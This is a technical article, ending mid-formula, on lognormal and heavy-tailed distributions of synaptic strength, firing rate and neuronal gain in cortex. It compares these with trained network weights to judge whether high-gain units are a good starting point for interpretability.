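# Lognormal and heavy-tailed distributions in cortex and in trained neural networks, and what they imply for finding high-gain units

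## Weights, firing rates and gain, and how to measure a skewed distribution

In a single patch of brain tissue, most neurons fire rarely and a few fire often. Most of the connections between them are weak and a few are strong. Neuroscientists usually describe this spread with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a positive quantity follows a bell curve. In trained artificial neural networks, including current language models, a few connections and units are also far larger than the rest.

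The resemblance matters to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. A large language model has billions of connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time. If a small minority of units carried most of the network's gain, meaning its responsiveness to input, an analyst could study that minority first and learn a lot for little effort. Scheler (2017), in *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian*, suggested something close to this for the brain: a signal that reaches the fastest-firing neurons can reach a whole group of neurons concerned with one feature, because activity then spreads from the fast neurons to their slower neighbours. (Scheler also allowed that the slow neurons may matter most for the response to input, so the idea was double-edged from the start.)

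Applying the idea to trained networks assumes that they have a similarly skewed distribution and that the units in its tail are the ones the network's behaviour depends on. Checking either assumption first requires defining the quantities and working out how much concentration a given distribution implies.

### Weights, activations and gain

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron passes a signal to another. To measure its strength, physiologists make the first neuron fire and record the voltage change in the second. In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) averaged many such responses and took the peak, in millivolts, as the strength of the connection. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes, or brief electrical pulses, it produces per second. Its gain describes how readily it fires. Scheler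 defines gain as the spike rate divided by the current injected into the cell, in hertz per nanoampere.

Scheler's simple model of a neuron puts the three quantities in one line:

r_j = g_j (Σ_i w_ij r_i − h_j)

The firing rate r_j of neuron j is its gain g_j times the weighted sum of its inputs, less an amount h_j of inhibition. Each input rate r_i is multiplied by the weight w_ij of its synapse. A unit in an artificial network does nearly the same arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, which is one number in a weight matrix, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a firing rate. The unit's gain is how much its activation changes for a given change in its input, which in practice can be defined in several ways.

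The cortical and network measures differ in two ways. A firing rate in these studies is usually an average over a recording or over many stimuli, while an activation belongs to one input, so a fair comparison has to average the activations too. Also, spikes divided by current is a ratio, whereas a change in output for a change in input is a slope, and the two can differ a lot for a neuron with a threshold. For example, a hypothetical cell that stays silent up to 150 picoamperes and fires 20 spikes per second at 200 has a ratio of 100 Hz/nA but an average slope above threshold of 400 Hz/nA. Some of the spread in measured gains may therefore come from differences in thresholds.

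### The distributions

The normal or Gaussian distribution is the symmetric bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. Weights in a trained network can be positive or negative, so anyone who wants to compare their sizes takes absolute values. If the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, their absolute values follow the half-normal distribution, with density

p(x) = (1/s) √(2/π) exp(−x²/2s²), for x ≥ 0.

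The half-normal distribution is the right half of the bell curve, doubled in height. Many networks start training with Gaussian weights, so the half-normal is the natural reference for any changes that training makes.

A quantity x is lognormal if ln x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is

p(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²), for x > 0.

The median of a lognormal distribution is e^μ, and the most convenient measure of its spread is the multiplicative width σ* = e^σ. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, recommend describing such data as "median times or divided by σ*", an interval that holds about two thirds of the values. Using σ* squared instead gives an interval that holds about 95%. One of their examples is insulin concentration in rat blood, originally reported as 296 ± 172 picomolar. Under a normal distribution, the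 95% range would start at −48, an impossible concentration. The lognormal description, 256 times or divided by 1.71, gives a 95% range of 87 to 753. When σ* is small, the lognormal is close to a normal distribution, and Scheler treats the two as the same when σ* is below about 1.2.

A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the strict sense, if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. This means that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(cx), grows without limit for every positive c. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, and so is the power law, whose density falls as x^(−α). The half-normal is not, and neither is the gamma distribution, a two-parameter family for positive quantities, because its tail is exponential. The Weibull distribution, whose tail falls as exp(−(x/λ)^k), is heavy-tailed only when k is below 1.

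Writers often use these terms loosely. Scheler calls the distribution of firing rates a power law and, a sentence later, lognormal. The two differ greatly in the far tail. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes α between 2 and 3 as typical for a power law. In that range the variance is infinite, while a lognormal has finite variance however wide it is.

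### Telling one family from another

The usual first step is to plot a histogram. On a linear axis, a skewed distribution appears as a tall spike at the left with a barely visible tail, so it helps to plot the logarithm of the values instead. In *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, Levenstein and Okun (2023) plot two distributions of firing rates with the same mean, from the prefrontal cortex in two brain states. The two are hard to compare on a linear axis but clearly different on a log axis. A bell shape on a log axis doesn't prove that the data are lognormal, because a gamma distribution also makes a bell there, with a longer left side. Levenstein and Okun found that the gamma fit firing rates better than the lognormal did.

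A straight line on a log-log plot is also unreliable evidence of a power law. A power law gives a straight line because ln p(x) equals −α ln x plus a constant, but other distributions can look nearly straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all cut off below 15, and all three samples looked roughly straight. The logarithm of the lognormal density is a parabola in ln x, with slope −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². With their values, μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the slope changes only from −1.6 at x = 15 to −2.2 at x = 150, which is too slight a bend to see in 100 noisy points.

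Measuring the slope of the line is worse still, because the result looks precise but can be far off. In another test, Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted straight lines to log-log histograms of them. The fitted exponent was 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins of growing width. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50.

The likelihood of a data set under a candidate distribution is the product of the densities that the candidate assigns to each observed value. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the parameters that make this product largest, with no bins involved. To compare two families, one fits both and adds up the differences in log density:

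R = Σ_i [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)]

A positive R favours the first family. But R can differ from zero by chance, so Clauset and colleagues apply Vuong's method, which uses the scatter of the individual terms to estimate how much R would fluctuate, and so gives a p-value. If the p-value is large, the honest conclusion is that the data are not enough to tell which family fits better.

The better-fitting of two families may still fit the data badly. A separate test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). It then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, refits each one and counts how often the gap is larger than for the real data. With 100 observations or fewer, this test could not rule out a power law even for the lognormal and exponential samples. Small samples are common in physiology.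 Three of the four sets of measured gains that Scheler tabulates contain fewer than 150 neurons.

Trained networks have the opposite problem, because their samples are so large that a strict test will reject any simple family of distributions. A single weight matrix may have 16 million entries, and at that size a gap of 0.004 between the data and the fitted curve is roughly ten times what chance would produce. It is more useful to measure how large the gap is and where it occurs.

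One can test this directly by fitting each family to the body of the data and checking its predictions for held-out quantiles. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted Weibull, gamma and lognormal curves to the middle 80% of the absolute weights in 1,220 matrices from six language models, then extrapolated to the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. Inside the fitted range, the gamma's likelihood was almost equal to the Weibull's, but the held-out percentiles distinguished the two. Outside a handful of unusual matrices, the lognormal's predicted 99th percentile was typically too large by a factor of four to ten, while the Weibull's typical error was between 7% and 35%.

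Comparing a lognormal with a half-normal shows why the lognormal overshoots on data like these. A lognormal that matches a half-normal at the 10th and 90th percentiles has σ close to 1, and it puts the 99th percentile 1.8 times too high and the 99.9th three times too high. An analyst who saw only the body of the distribution and assumed it was lognormal would expect a population of very large weights that does not exist.

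Neither method is informative about the most extreme entries. In a matrix of 16 million weights, 16,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and making one of them far larger would not change that percentile or any lower one. Finding such a weight requires looking directly at the largest values.

### How much of the total the largest values hold

Suppose the strengths in some population are lognormal. What share of the total do the strongest 10% hold? Write each value as x = e^(μ+σZ), with Z a standard normal variable. The top fraction p are the values with Z above z, where z is the (1 − p) quantile of the standard normal: 1.282 for the top 10% and 2.326 for the top 1%. Writing φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution, the contribution of these values to the mean is

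∫ from z to ∞ of e^(μ+σt) φ(t) dt = e^(μ+σ²/2) Φ(σ − z),

which follows from completing the square in the exponent. The mean of the whole population is e^(μ+σ²/2). Dividing one by the other leaves

share of the top fraction p = Φ(σ − z).

The result depends only on the width, not on the median. For a half-normal, the same reasoning gives exp(−t²/2), where a standard normal variable exceeds t in absolute value with probability p (t is 1.645 for p = 10% and 2.576 for p = 1%).

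The table applies these formulas at widths of 1.8, 2.2 and 3, roughly the averages that Scheler gives for gains, firing rates and synaptic strengths. It also includes a power law with exponent 2.5 for contrast.

| Distribution | Share held by top 10% | Share held by top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 26% | 3.6% | 3.8 |
| Lognormal, σ* = 1.8 | 24% | 4.1% | 3.9 |
| Lognormal, σ* = 2.2 | 31% | 6.2% | 6.3 |
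| Lognormal, σ* = 3 | 43% | 11% | 13 |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 46% | 22% | 14 |

A lognormal of modest width is hardly more concentrated than a half-normal, the distribution of the absolute values of a zero-mean Gaussian. At σ* = 1.8, the top 10% of values hold slightly less of the total under the lognormal than under the half-normal, and the two shares are equal at a σ* of about 1.9. Only the lognormal is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the difference is small until far into the tail. Even the top one in a million values hold only about two and a half times as much of the total under the lognormal, and their share is negligible under both distributions.

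Gain has a narrower distribution than weights or firing rates, which counts against the proposal to start with high-gain units. If gains in a network were spread as they are in brain tissue, the top 1% of units would hold about 4% of the total gain. Calling the distribution lognormal doesn't strengthen the case for the proposal unless σ* is also given.

The formula works on real data. Song and colleagues fitted their connection strengths with a lognormal of σ = 0.9355 (σ* of about 2.5). They also counted directly from the measurements that the strongest 17% of connections held about half of the total strength, and the formula gives 49%. Under a half-normal, the top 24% would hold half.

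The answer also depends on what one adds up. If the inputs to a unit vary independently and equally, each weight contributes to the variance of the summed input in proportion to its square. Squaring a lognormal quantity doubles σ, so the top 10% then hold 46%, 62% and 82% of the total at the three widths, against 44% for a half-normal. By this measure, a lognormal can be much more concentrated than a Gaussian at synaptic widths, but only slightly more at the width of gains.

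### Signs, zeros and missing connections

Almost all cortical neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory, a regularity called Dale's principle, so an excitatory synapse cannot turn negative. A unit in a trained network usually has outgoing weights of both signs. Taking absolute values makes the two comparable and seems to lose little information about the shape of the weight distribution. In the two language models that Ding checked for this, the mean weight of each matrix was within 1% of a standard deviation from zero, and in six matrices from one of them, the distributions of positive and negative weights had nearly identical shapes. However, absolute values hide cancellation between large weights of opposite sign, which can add up to almost nothing when their inputs rise together, so a share of total magnitude doesn't measure net effect.

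A lognormal density falls to zero as x approaches zero, whereas a half-normal density is highest there. On a log scale, the many near-zero entries of a Gaussian matrix therefore form a long left tail, which inflates any width computed from logarithms. The standard deviation of ln|x| for a zero-mean Gaussian x is π/√8, or 1.11, whatever the scale of the weights. This corresponds to a σ* of 3.0, the same width that synapses show, so a freshly initialised Gaussian weight matrix would closely match published values for cortex even though its weights are not lognormal. The top 10% of those weights by magnitude hold 26% of the total, compared with 43% for a true lognormal of that width. Top shares, or upper percentiles as multiples of the median, are more reliable measures because the smallest values barely affect them.

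Song and colleagues tested 8,050 possible connections between neighbouring neurons, and their lognormal describes only the 931 they detected. A dense weight matrix, by contrast, has an entry for every pair of units, and in the six matrices that Ding examined for exact zeros, no more than about two entries in a million were zero.

Some of the connections that seem to be missing in tissue are truly absent, and others are too weak to detect. The second group is very large in the cerebellum. In *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*, Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) used data on the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells. Anatomy predicted far more connections than electrodes could find, which implied that over 80% of the synapses gave no detectable response. Brunel and colleagues also calculated the distribution of weights that a simple model neuron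 with only excitatory inputs should have if it stores as many associations as it can. The distribution is part of a Gaussian, highest at zero, plus a spike at zero from completely silent synapses. In the limiting case where the neuron needs no safety margin against noise, half of the synapses are silent and the weights of the rest follow an exact half-normal distribution.

That result is a reason for caution about the left side of any synaptic histogram. If the instrument misses weak synapses, the counts will fall towards zero there even if the true density does not, and that fall is much of the reason a lognormal appears to fit. Firing rates have a milder version of this problem, because electrodes that record many cells at once tend to miss the slow ones. Levenstein and Okun compared such recordings with recordings from a more laborious method that targets single cells. The slower half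 of the neurons produced 8.7% of the spikes in the many-cell recordings and 4.1% in the single-cell recordings, though the two sets also came from different brain areas.

How concentrated cortex looks compared with a Gaussian matrix depends on which pairs of neurons are counted. Among the connections that Song and colleagues detected, the strongest 17% hold half of the total strength, which is not far from the 24% in a Gaussian matrix. Counting every tested pair, with the undetected connections as zeros, reduces that share to 2%, which makes cortex look far more concentrated than the Gaussian matrix.

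## Recordings from brain tissue: synaptic strengths, firing rates and excitability

Neuroscientists have measured synaptic strength far more thoroughly than gain, the quantity that the proposal about high-gain units depends on. The largest synapse data sets hold between about 600 and 2,000 measurements each, and the widths of their fitted distributions agree fairly well. The gain measurements that Scheler collected come from only 418 neurons in four groups, and one group has a far wider distribution than the other three. The evidence on firing rates is somewhere in between. A minority of neurons clearly produces most of the spikes, but researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution.

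### Synaptic strengths

Song and colleagues recorded from up to four neurons at once in slices of visual cortex from rats 12 to 20 days old. All the neurons were large pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cell type of cortex, in layer 5. The connections between them had a mean strength of 0.77 mV. Far more connections exceeded 1 mV than the best-fitting normal or exponential distribution predicted, and a lognormal with a median of 0.50 mV and a σ* of 2.5 fitted better.

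The formula first printed with the fit had a misplaced exponent and, read literally, gives a width σ* of 3.8. Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005), in *Correction*, moved the exponent, which lowers σ* to 2.5. The measured mean supports the correction, because the corrected curve has a mean of 0.77 mV, exactly as observed, while the misprinted one would have a mean of 1.2 mV. Scheler lists a width of 3.36 for 1,004 connections of the same kind, from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. That fit also implies a mean of 1.2 mV. If the two data sets overlap as much as they seem to, 2.5 is the better figure for both.

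To illustrate the effect of such a tail, Song and colleagues considered a patch of cortex 300 micrometres square, which holds about 400 of these cells. Each cell would receive connections from about 44 of the others, only two or three of them stronger than 2 mV. If the neurons that make those two or three connections fired together, they might make the receiving cell fire. A single connection above 10 mV might be enough, but only about one in a thousand is that strong.

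Strong connections also clustered. Pairs of neurons connected in both directions were four times as common as expected by chance, and their connections averaged 0.95 mV, against 0.61 mV for one-way connections. The group pictured the circuit as a skeleton of strong connections surrounded by many weaker ones, and added that the weaker ones could also drive a cell if enough were active at the same time.

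Cortex can have a few very strong connections without having unusually strong neurons. Suppose that each cell's 44 incoming strengths were independent draws from the fitted lognormal. Total input per cell would then have a standard deviation of only 18% of the mean, and the 10% of cells with the most input would receive about 14% of the input to all cells. Summing 44 draws removes most of the skew, so individual neurons would stand out only if strong connections clustered on the same cells. Song and colleagues found a weak correlation between the strengths of connections that share a neuron, but left open whether cortex has hub neurons of this kind.

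Scheler tabulated eight sets of synaptic measurements, with widths (σ*) from 1.93 in the hippocampus to 3.85 in the cerebellum and an average of about 2.9. Six of the eight contain 104 connections or fewer, and the smallest has 26. One of the two larger sets contains measurements of a labelled receptor subunit at 560 sites in mouse cortex, not electrical recordings. The largest width comes from the cerebellar synapses that Brunel and colleagues described with part of a Gaussian. A half-normal population would produce an apparent σ* of 3.0, so a large width in these synapses is weak evidence for a lognormal.

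Electrical recordings can also miss weak synapses. Song and colleagues could resolve responses as small as 0.01 mV, but they decided whether a connection existed from as few as ten trials, so they may have missed synapses that rarely release transmitter. Most excitatory synapses onto pyramidal cells sit on spines, small protrusions from the neuron's receiving branches. A microscope can find a spine even if its synapse produces no measurable response, and larger spines tend to carry stronger synapses.

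Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011), in *Multiplicative Dynamics Underlie the Emergence of the Log-Normal Distribution of Spine Sizes*, imaged spines through a small window in the skulls of living mice, six times at four-day intervals. They estimated each spine's size from its brightness. The 579 spines present throughout, on eight neurons in four mice, had a σ* of 2.1, and measurement noise accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Leaving out spines that appeared or vanished probably narrowed the distribution, because spine size correlates with age. Only about 5% of the variation in log size came from differences between neurons, and nearly all the rest was between spines on the same neuron. This is another reason not to treat a skewed distribution of weights as evidence of unusual units.

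#### One population or two

The strongest evidence against a single lognormal for synapses comes from electron microscopy. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) reconstructed a 250 by 140 by 90 micrometre block of mouse visual cortex. They found 1,960 synapses between 334 pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 and measured the volume of the spine head at each synapse. On a log scale, the histogram of volumes bulged on the right instead of falling smoothly like a bell curve, and two overlapping lognormals fitted much better than one (p < 10⁻³⁹).

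The small group contains 77% of the synapses and has a median volume of about 0.04 cubic micrometres. The large group's median is about four and a half times greater. Each group is narrow, with a σ* of about 1.7. A half-normal distribution would be much wider on a log scale, so the scarcity of very small synapses in this tissue seems to be real and not just the result of electrodes missing them.

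Fitting two groups instead of one hardly changes the share of total volume in the largest synapses. In the two-group fit, the largest 10% of synapses hold 36% of the volume and the largest 1% hold 6.5%. In a single lognormal with the same σ* as all 1,960 synapses together, about 2.3, those shares would be 33% and 6.8%.

The division into small and large synapses does change what a synapse's size means. In 160 of the connections, one neuron contacted another through exactly two synapses. Because both synapses link the same two cells, a learning rule that depends on those cells' firing should change them in the same direction. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated that both synapses belonged to the small group in 49% of pairs, both to the large group in 33%, and one to each in only 18%. After they accounted for group membership, the remaining variation in size was uncorrelated between the two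 synapses in a pair. They tentatively suggest that activity may determine which group a synapse joins, while much of the variation within a group is spontaneous fluctuation. If so, ranking synapses within the large group by size would mostly reflect that fluctuation.

The evidence for two peaks is weaker than the evidence for a better fit. In the paired synapses, a two-peaked curve beat a one-peaked curve with a p-value of 0.04. The two peaks also disappeared when the researchers included every excitatory synapse onto the same cells. Most of these synapses came from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block. The researchers suggest that those axons come from several cell types with different distributions of synapse size, which blur together when pooled. The smooth lognormal in earlier, pooled data may therefore be a mixture of distributions.

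Spines in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, divide similarly. *Overexpression of Synaptopodin increases the number of spine apparatuses and active synapses* fitted separate lognormals to spines with and without synaptopodin, a protein associated with an internal structure of large spines. In normal mice, the median size was about 4.5 times greater for spines with the protein. The fit was good for the smaller spines (r² of 0.94) but poor for the larger ones (0.64), which matter most here.

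Learning may not be the reason the large synapses are large. Rößler, Jungenitz and colleagues (2023), in *Skewed distribution of spines is independent of presynaptic transmitter release*, found that the skew does not depend on synaptic transmission or plasticity.

The table sets the larger synapse studies beside Scheler's average. The last column applies the lognormal formula for the share of the top 10%.

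| Study | What it measured | Sample | σ* | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Voltage response, rat visual cortex | 931 connections | 2.5 | 36% |
| Loewenstein and colleagues | Spine brightness, mouse auditory cortex | 579 spines | 2.1 | 29% |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Spine-head volume, mouse visual cortex | 1,960 synapses | 2.3 | 33% |
| Scheler | Average of eight sets, several tissues | 26 to 1,004 per set | 2.9 | 41% |

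The distributions in the three individual studies are all narrower than the average. The share for a half-normal distribution is 26%, so cortical synaptic strengths are more concentrated than Gaussian weights, but less so than the often-quoted width of 3 implies.

### Firing rates

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats by touching one cell at a time with a glass electrode. They found cells by the change in electrical resistance on contact, and a cell needed to fire only once to enter the sample, so they avoided most of the usual bias towards neurons that fire often.

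The 145 neurons analysed had a median spontaneous rate of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9. The fastest 23 neurons, 16% of the sample, produced half of the spikes. A lognormal matched to the median and mean has a σ* of 2.9, and one matched to the fastest neurons' share of the spikes has a σ* of 2.7.

Scheler lists the same data with a σ* of 1.98 and a median of 4.95 spikes per second. Under that curve, the top 16% of neurons would produce 38% of the spikes, but the experimenters found that they produced half. The median is also wrong, since it was below 3 spikes per second in every condition that Hromádka and colleagues reported, with or without sound. The error may have arisen because Scheler often had only published histograms to fit curves to. The average goodness of fit across Scheler's data sets was 0.92, but a curve can match the outline of a histogram well and still misplace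 the tail.

Scheler's average width of about 2.2 for firing rates covers five data sets from living animals, with widths from 1.98 to 2.58. They come from auditory and visual areas of cortex, the cerebellum and the inferior colliculus, a midbrain nucleus. Two more data sets, with widths of 1.46 and 1.56, come from Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in slices or as isolated cell bodies. Including them lowers the average to 2.0.

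The Purkinje data help separate the effects of the cell from those of its inputs. These neurons fire spontaneously, without synaptic stimulation, so differences between them must come mostly from the cells themselves. At a width of 1.5, the top 10% of cells would produce only 19% of the spikes, less than under a half-normal distribution. In living animals, the width for the same cell type is 1.98. Much of the inequality in these cells' firing rates therefore seems to depend on the surrounding circuit.

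#### Gamma or lognormal

Hromádka and colleagues compared the lognormal only with an exponential, which fit poorly, particularly for neurons that fire slowly. Another skewed distribution might fit better than the lognormal. They had to remove zero rates before fitting because zero has no logarithm. Each neuron contributed up to five values to the fit, one for each band of sound frequencies.

In an earlier comparison across eight data sets, the lognormal fit better in five and the gamma in three. Levenstein and Okun, who prefer the gamma, repeated the comparison with better recordings. One set covered 106 neurons from the barrel cortex of mice, which processes signals from the whiskers, and was made with the same kind of contact recording that Hromádka and colleagues used. With 14 almost silent neurons excluded, a gamma with shape 0.38 and scale 22.3 closely matched the distribution of spikes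 across neurons, while no lognormal did. The two differ at low firing rates, where the gamma's longer left tail on a log scale matches the data.

The gamma fit does not weaken the claim that a few neurons dominate, even though a gamma is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Under the fitted gamma, the fastest 10% of the non-silent neurons produce about 49% of the spikes, more than under a lognormal at any of the widths Scheler lists for firing rates. A lognormal would need a σ* of 3.5 to match that. The fastest 1% produce about 10% of the spikes under the gamma and 14% under the matching lognormal. Much of the gamma's inequality comes from its large number of very slow neurons, and the gamma has fewer extremely fast neurons than the lognormal.

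Levenstein and Okun call the gamma distribution accurate and convenient, but expect that a curve with more parameters might fit better. They also found that the shape differs between brain areas, so no single width will describe the whole brain. Of the areas they compared, spikes were spread most evenly in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to cortex, and least evenly in two parts of the hippocampus.

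#### Silent neurons and other cell types

Levenstein and Okun estimate from the contact recordings in barrel cortex that about 15% of neurons fire less than once in 100 seconds, another 25% fire between that rate and once per second, and about 25% fire more than ten times per second. These estimates contradict an earlier suggestion that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent, which would have meant that any distribution fitted to the firing neurons described only a small minority. Recordings that miss slow cells therefore understate how unequal firing rates are, but the inequality is not an artifact of missing those cells.

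The fastest-firing neurons may belong to a different class from the rest. In the recordings by Hromádka and colleagues, all seven neurons that averaged more than 20 spikes per second during and after tones had narrow spikes, which are typical of fast-spiking inhibitory interneurons. The researchers could not confirm the cell types under a microscope, so the identification is only probable. If it is right, part of the tail in the pooled distribution comes from mixing two kinds of neuron, and selecting the fastest cells would pick out many that mainly suppress the activity of their neighbours.

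A high firing rate in one neuron also differs from a strong response across the population. Half of the neurons in that study did not significantly change their firing in response to any of the simple sounds. At any moment, fewer than 5% were firing more than 20 spikes per second above baseline.

### Excitability

Scheler gives five widths for gain.

| Neurons | Number | σ* |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsal striatum, rat, in slices | 28 | 1.82 |
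| Nucleus accumbens shell, rat, in slices | 24 | 2.01 |
| Globus pallidus, rat, labelled in vivo | 146 | 3.46 |
| Globus pallidus, computer model | 10,000 | 1.88 |
| Visual cortex, cat, in vivo, all cell types | 220 | 1.75 |

Scheler excludes the globus pallidus recordings as an outlier and averages the remaining samples to get 1.86. By far the largest of those samples consists of simulated neurons. Without it, the average is the same, but only three measured groups remain. With the globus pallidus recordings included, the four measured groups average 2.3, about the same as the value for firing rates in living animals. The claim that gain has a narrower distribution than firing rate therefore depends on excluding one of the four measured data sets, which contains more than a third of the measured neurons.

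There may be a reason to exclude the globus pallidus result. The most common gain in those recordings was 6.6 Hz/nA, and the test current was 100 picoamperes, so a cell with that gain fired less than once per second. Cells firing that slowly are close to threshold, so differences in threshold alone could account for some of the extra width. Scheler doesn't discuss this possibility, and the published summary isn't detailed enough to check it.

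#### The striatal evidence

Scheler lists the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex involved in movement and habit, among the tissues in which rates, weights and gains are lognormal. This matters to Scheler's argument because striatal neurons lack the strong mutual excitation found in cortex. If they have the same lognormal distributions, mutual excitation cannot be the general explanation.

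The evidence for it is much narrower. A 2005 conference abstract reports responses to injected current in brain slices, from 28 neurons in the dorsal striatum and 24 in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, a region at the bottom of the striatum. Scheler gives no firing rates from the striatum of a living animal and no table of striatal synaptic weights. The neurons described as "striatal" include some from the globus pallidus, which is a neighbouring nucleus that receives output from the striatum.

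Scheler notes that two of the slice distributions, the responses to a current of 200 picoamperes and the gains in the nucleus accumbens, appear normal rather than lognormal. The table still lists a lognormal width of 2.01 for the accumbens gains and includes them in the average. It is also unclear what the values measure, because the figure caption calls them gains while the main text describes them as the current needed to reach threshold, which is a different property.

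The measurements were also coarse. Each current pulse was about 200 picoamperes and lasted 300 milliseconds. At the median gain for the dorsal striatum, 69 Hz/nA, a cell would fire about four spikes per pulse, so one spike more or less changes the estimated gain by about a quarter. With 28 cells and counts this small, a lognormal, a gamma and a somewhat skewed normal curve would be hard to tell apart.

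#### Gain in cortex

The best gain data in the table come from 220 neurons in the visual cortex of living cats. Their gains have a σ* of 1.75 and are hardly more concentrated than a half-normal distribution, so the sample includes high-gain neurons but they don't dominate it.

This set also pools several cell types. When Scheler looked at the 33 fast-spiking interneurons alone, their gains did not follow a lognormal. Scheler suggests that the sample may be too small, which is possible. But fast-spiking cells are known to fire faster than other neurons given the same current, so including them would lengthen the pool's right tail even if each cell type had a symmetric distribution. Fitting each type separately would test this, but 33 cells are too few for a convincing test.

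None of these data sets includes synaptic strengths, natural firing rates and gain for the same neurons, so they can't show whether high-gain neurons also fire fast, or whether either kind has unusually strong connections. Scheler cites two papers for the claim that fast-firing neurons have stronger and more directed connections than slow ones, but one of them describes a network model.

### Whether the same neurons stay on top

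Choosing neurons by their firing rate makes sense only if the ranking lasts. Mizuseki and Buzsáki (2013), in *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex*, found lognormal-like rates in every brain state they examined. Individual neurons' rates were correlated across brain states, and between familiar and new environments. In lecture slides, Buzsaki (2019) showed a similar correlation between baseline and task activity in mouse barrel cortex and in two areas of the monkey brain.

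Levenstein and Okun describe how the distribution of log firing rates across the population stretches when an animal passes from deeper sleep into REM sleep, or from low to high arousal while awake. Individual neurons largely keep their places in the ranking.

Fast-firing neurons also change least in proportion to their usual rate. In *Brain state transitions primarily impact the spontaneous rate of slow-firing neurons*, Dearnley, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared natural and drug-induced changes of state in cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. They found a similar pattern across these conditions and regions: almost all fast-firing neurons changed by a small proportion, while slow-firing neurons varied widely and changed more on average. They could reproduce this pattern with a joint gamma model of the rates in two states but not with a joint lognormal one, which is a second, independent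 reason to prefer the gamma.

A change that is large in proportion can be small in absolute terms. A hypothetical neuron that goes from 0.5 to 1.5 spikes per second triples its rate but adds only one spike per second, while one that goes from 20 to 24 adds four but raises its rate by only 20%. Which change matters more depends on how downstream neurons respond to their inputs. A cell that adds up its inputs receives a bigger change from the fast neuron, while one that is sensitive to relative changes would respond more to the slow neuron.

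A similar pattern appears over much shorter times. Scheler re-analysed recordings of 100 neurons from a visual area of the monkey brain, made while the animals looked at 77 images ten times each. For nearly every neuron, the variance of the spike count was about twice its mean. Relative variability therefore falls as the rate rises. If one neuron's mean count is four times another's, its standard deviation is about half as large relative to its mean.

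Levenstein and Okun trace the stability of the ranking to what they call a neuron's ground state, a mode of slow, irregular firing in which it spends most of its time. The ground-state rate differs greatly between neurons and largely determines their average rates. When a neuron in the hippocampus or thalamus responds to its preferred place or head direction, it spends more time in separate, faster modes. Sorting neurons by average rate therefore sorts them mainly by ground-state rate, and much less by how strongly they respond. Buzsaki's slides are consistent with this, showing correlations of only 0.22 and 0.41 between the firing rates of hippocampal neurons and the number and size of the places where each one is active.

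Synapses keep their ranking less well. Over 20 days, about 70% of the spines that Loewenstein and colleagues followed changed in size by at least half, although the average log size on each neuron stayed the same. In their fitted model, the correlation between a spine's log sizes is about 0.6 after 20 days and less than 0.3 after 200 days. The distribution persists while the synapses in its tail are gradually replaced. A list of the strongest synapses would therefore go out of date within months, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it.

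## Theory and controlled training: what produces a skewed distribution

Synapses keep changing size while the distribution of their sizes stays about the same, so the distribution's shape probably comes from the way synapses change. Several kinds of change can produce a lognormal or similarly skewed distribution. Under some, a weight becomes large because learning has favoured it, while under others it becomes large mostly by chance.

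### Sums and products

Suppose many connections start with strength 1 and each goes through 400 random changes. If every change adds or subtracts 0.05, the final strengths follow a normal distribution around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √400 = 1. About 16% of them are negative. If every change instead raises or lowers the strength by 5%, the logarithm of the strength moves up or down by about 0.05 each time. After 400 changes, the standard deviation of the logarithm is close to 1, so the strengths are lognormal with a σ* of about 2.7. They all stay positive, their median falls to 0.61, and the strongest 10% of connections account for 39% of the total strength.

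Both results follow from the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent quantities is close to normal. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the theorem also applies to proportional changes. All the connections in this example started the same and followed the same rule, so the ones in the tail are there by chance.

Proportional changes alone keep widening a distribution. After 1,600 changes of 5%, σ reaches 2 and the top 10% of values hold 76% of the total. For the distribution to be stable, something must also pull the values back. In the simplest version, each step also moves the logarithm a small fraction k of the way towards a typical value. The variance of the logarithm then settles near s²/(2k), where s is the size of the random steps. With steps of 5%, a pull of 0.125% per step holds σ at 1, and the distribution stays lognormal.

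A different restoring term gives a different shape. In a Kesten process, each step multiplies the value by a random factor a and then adds a small random amount b:

x′ = a x + b

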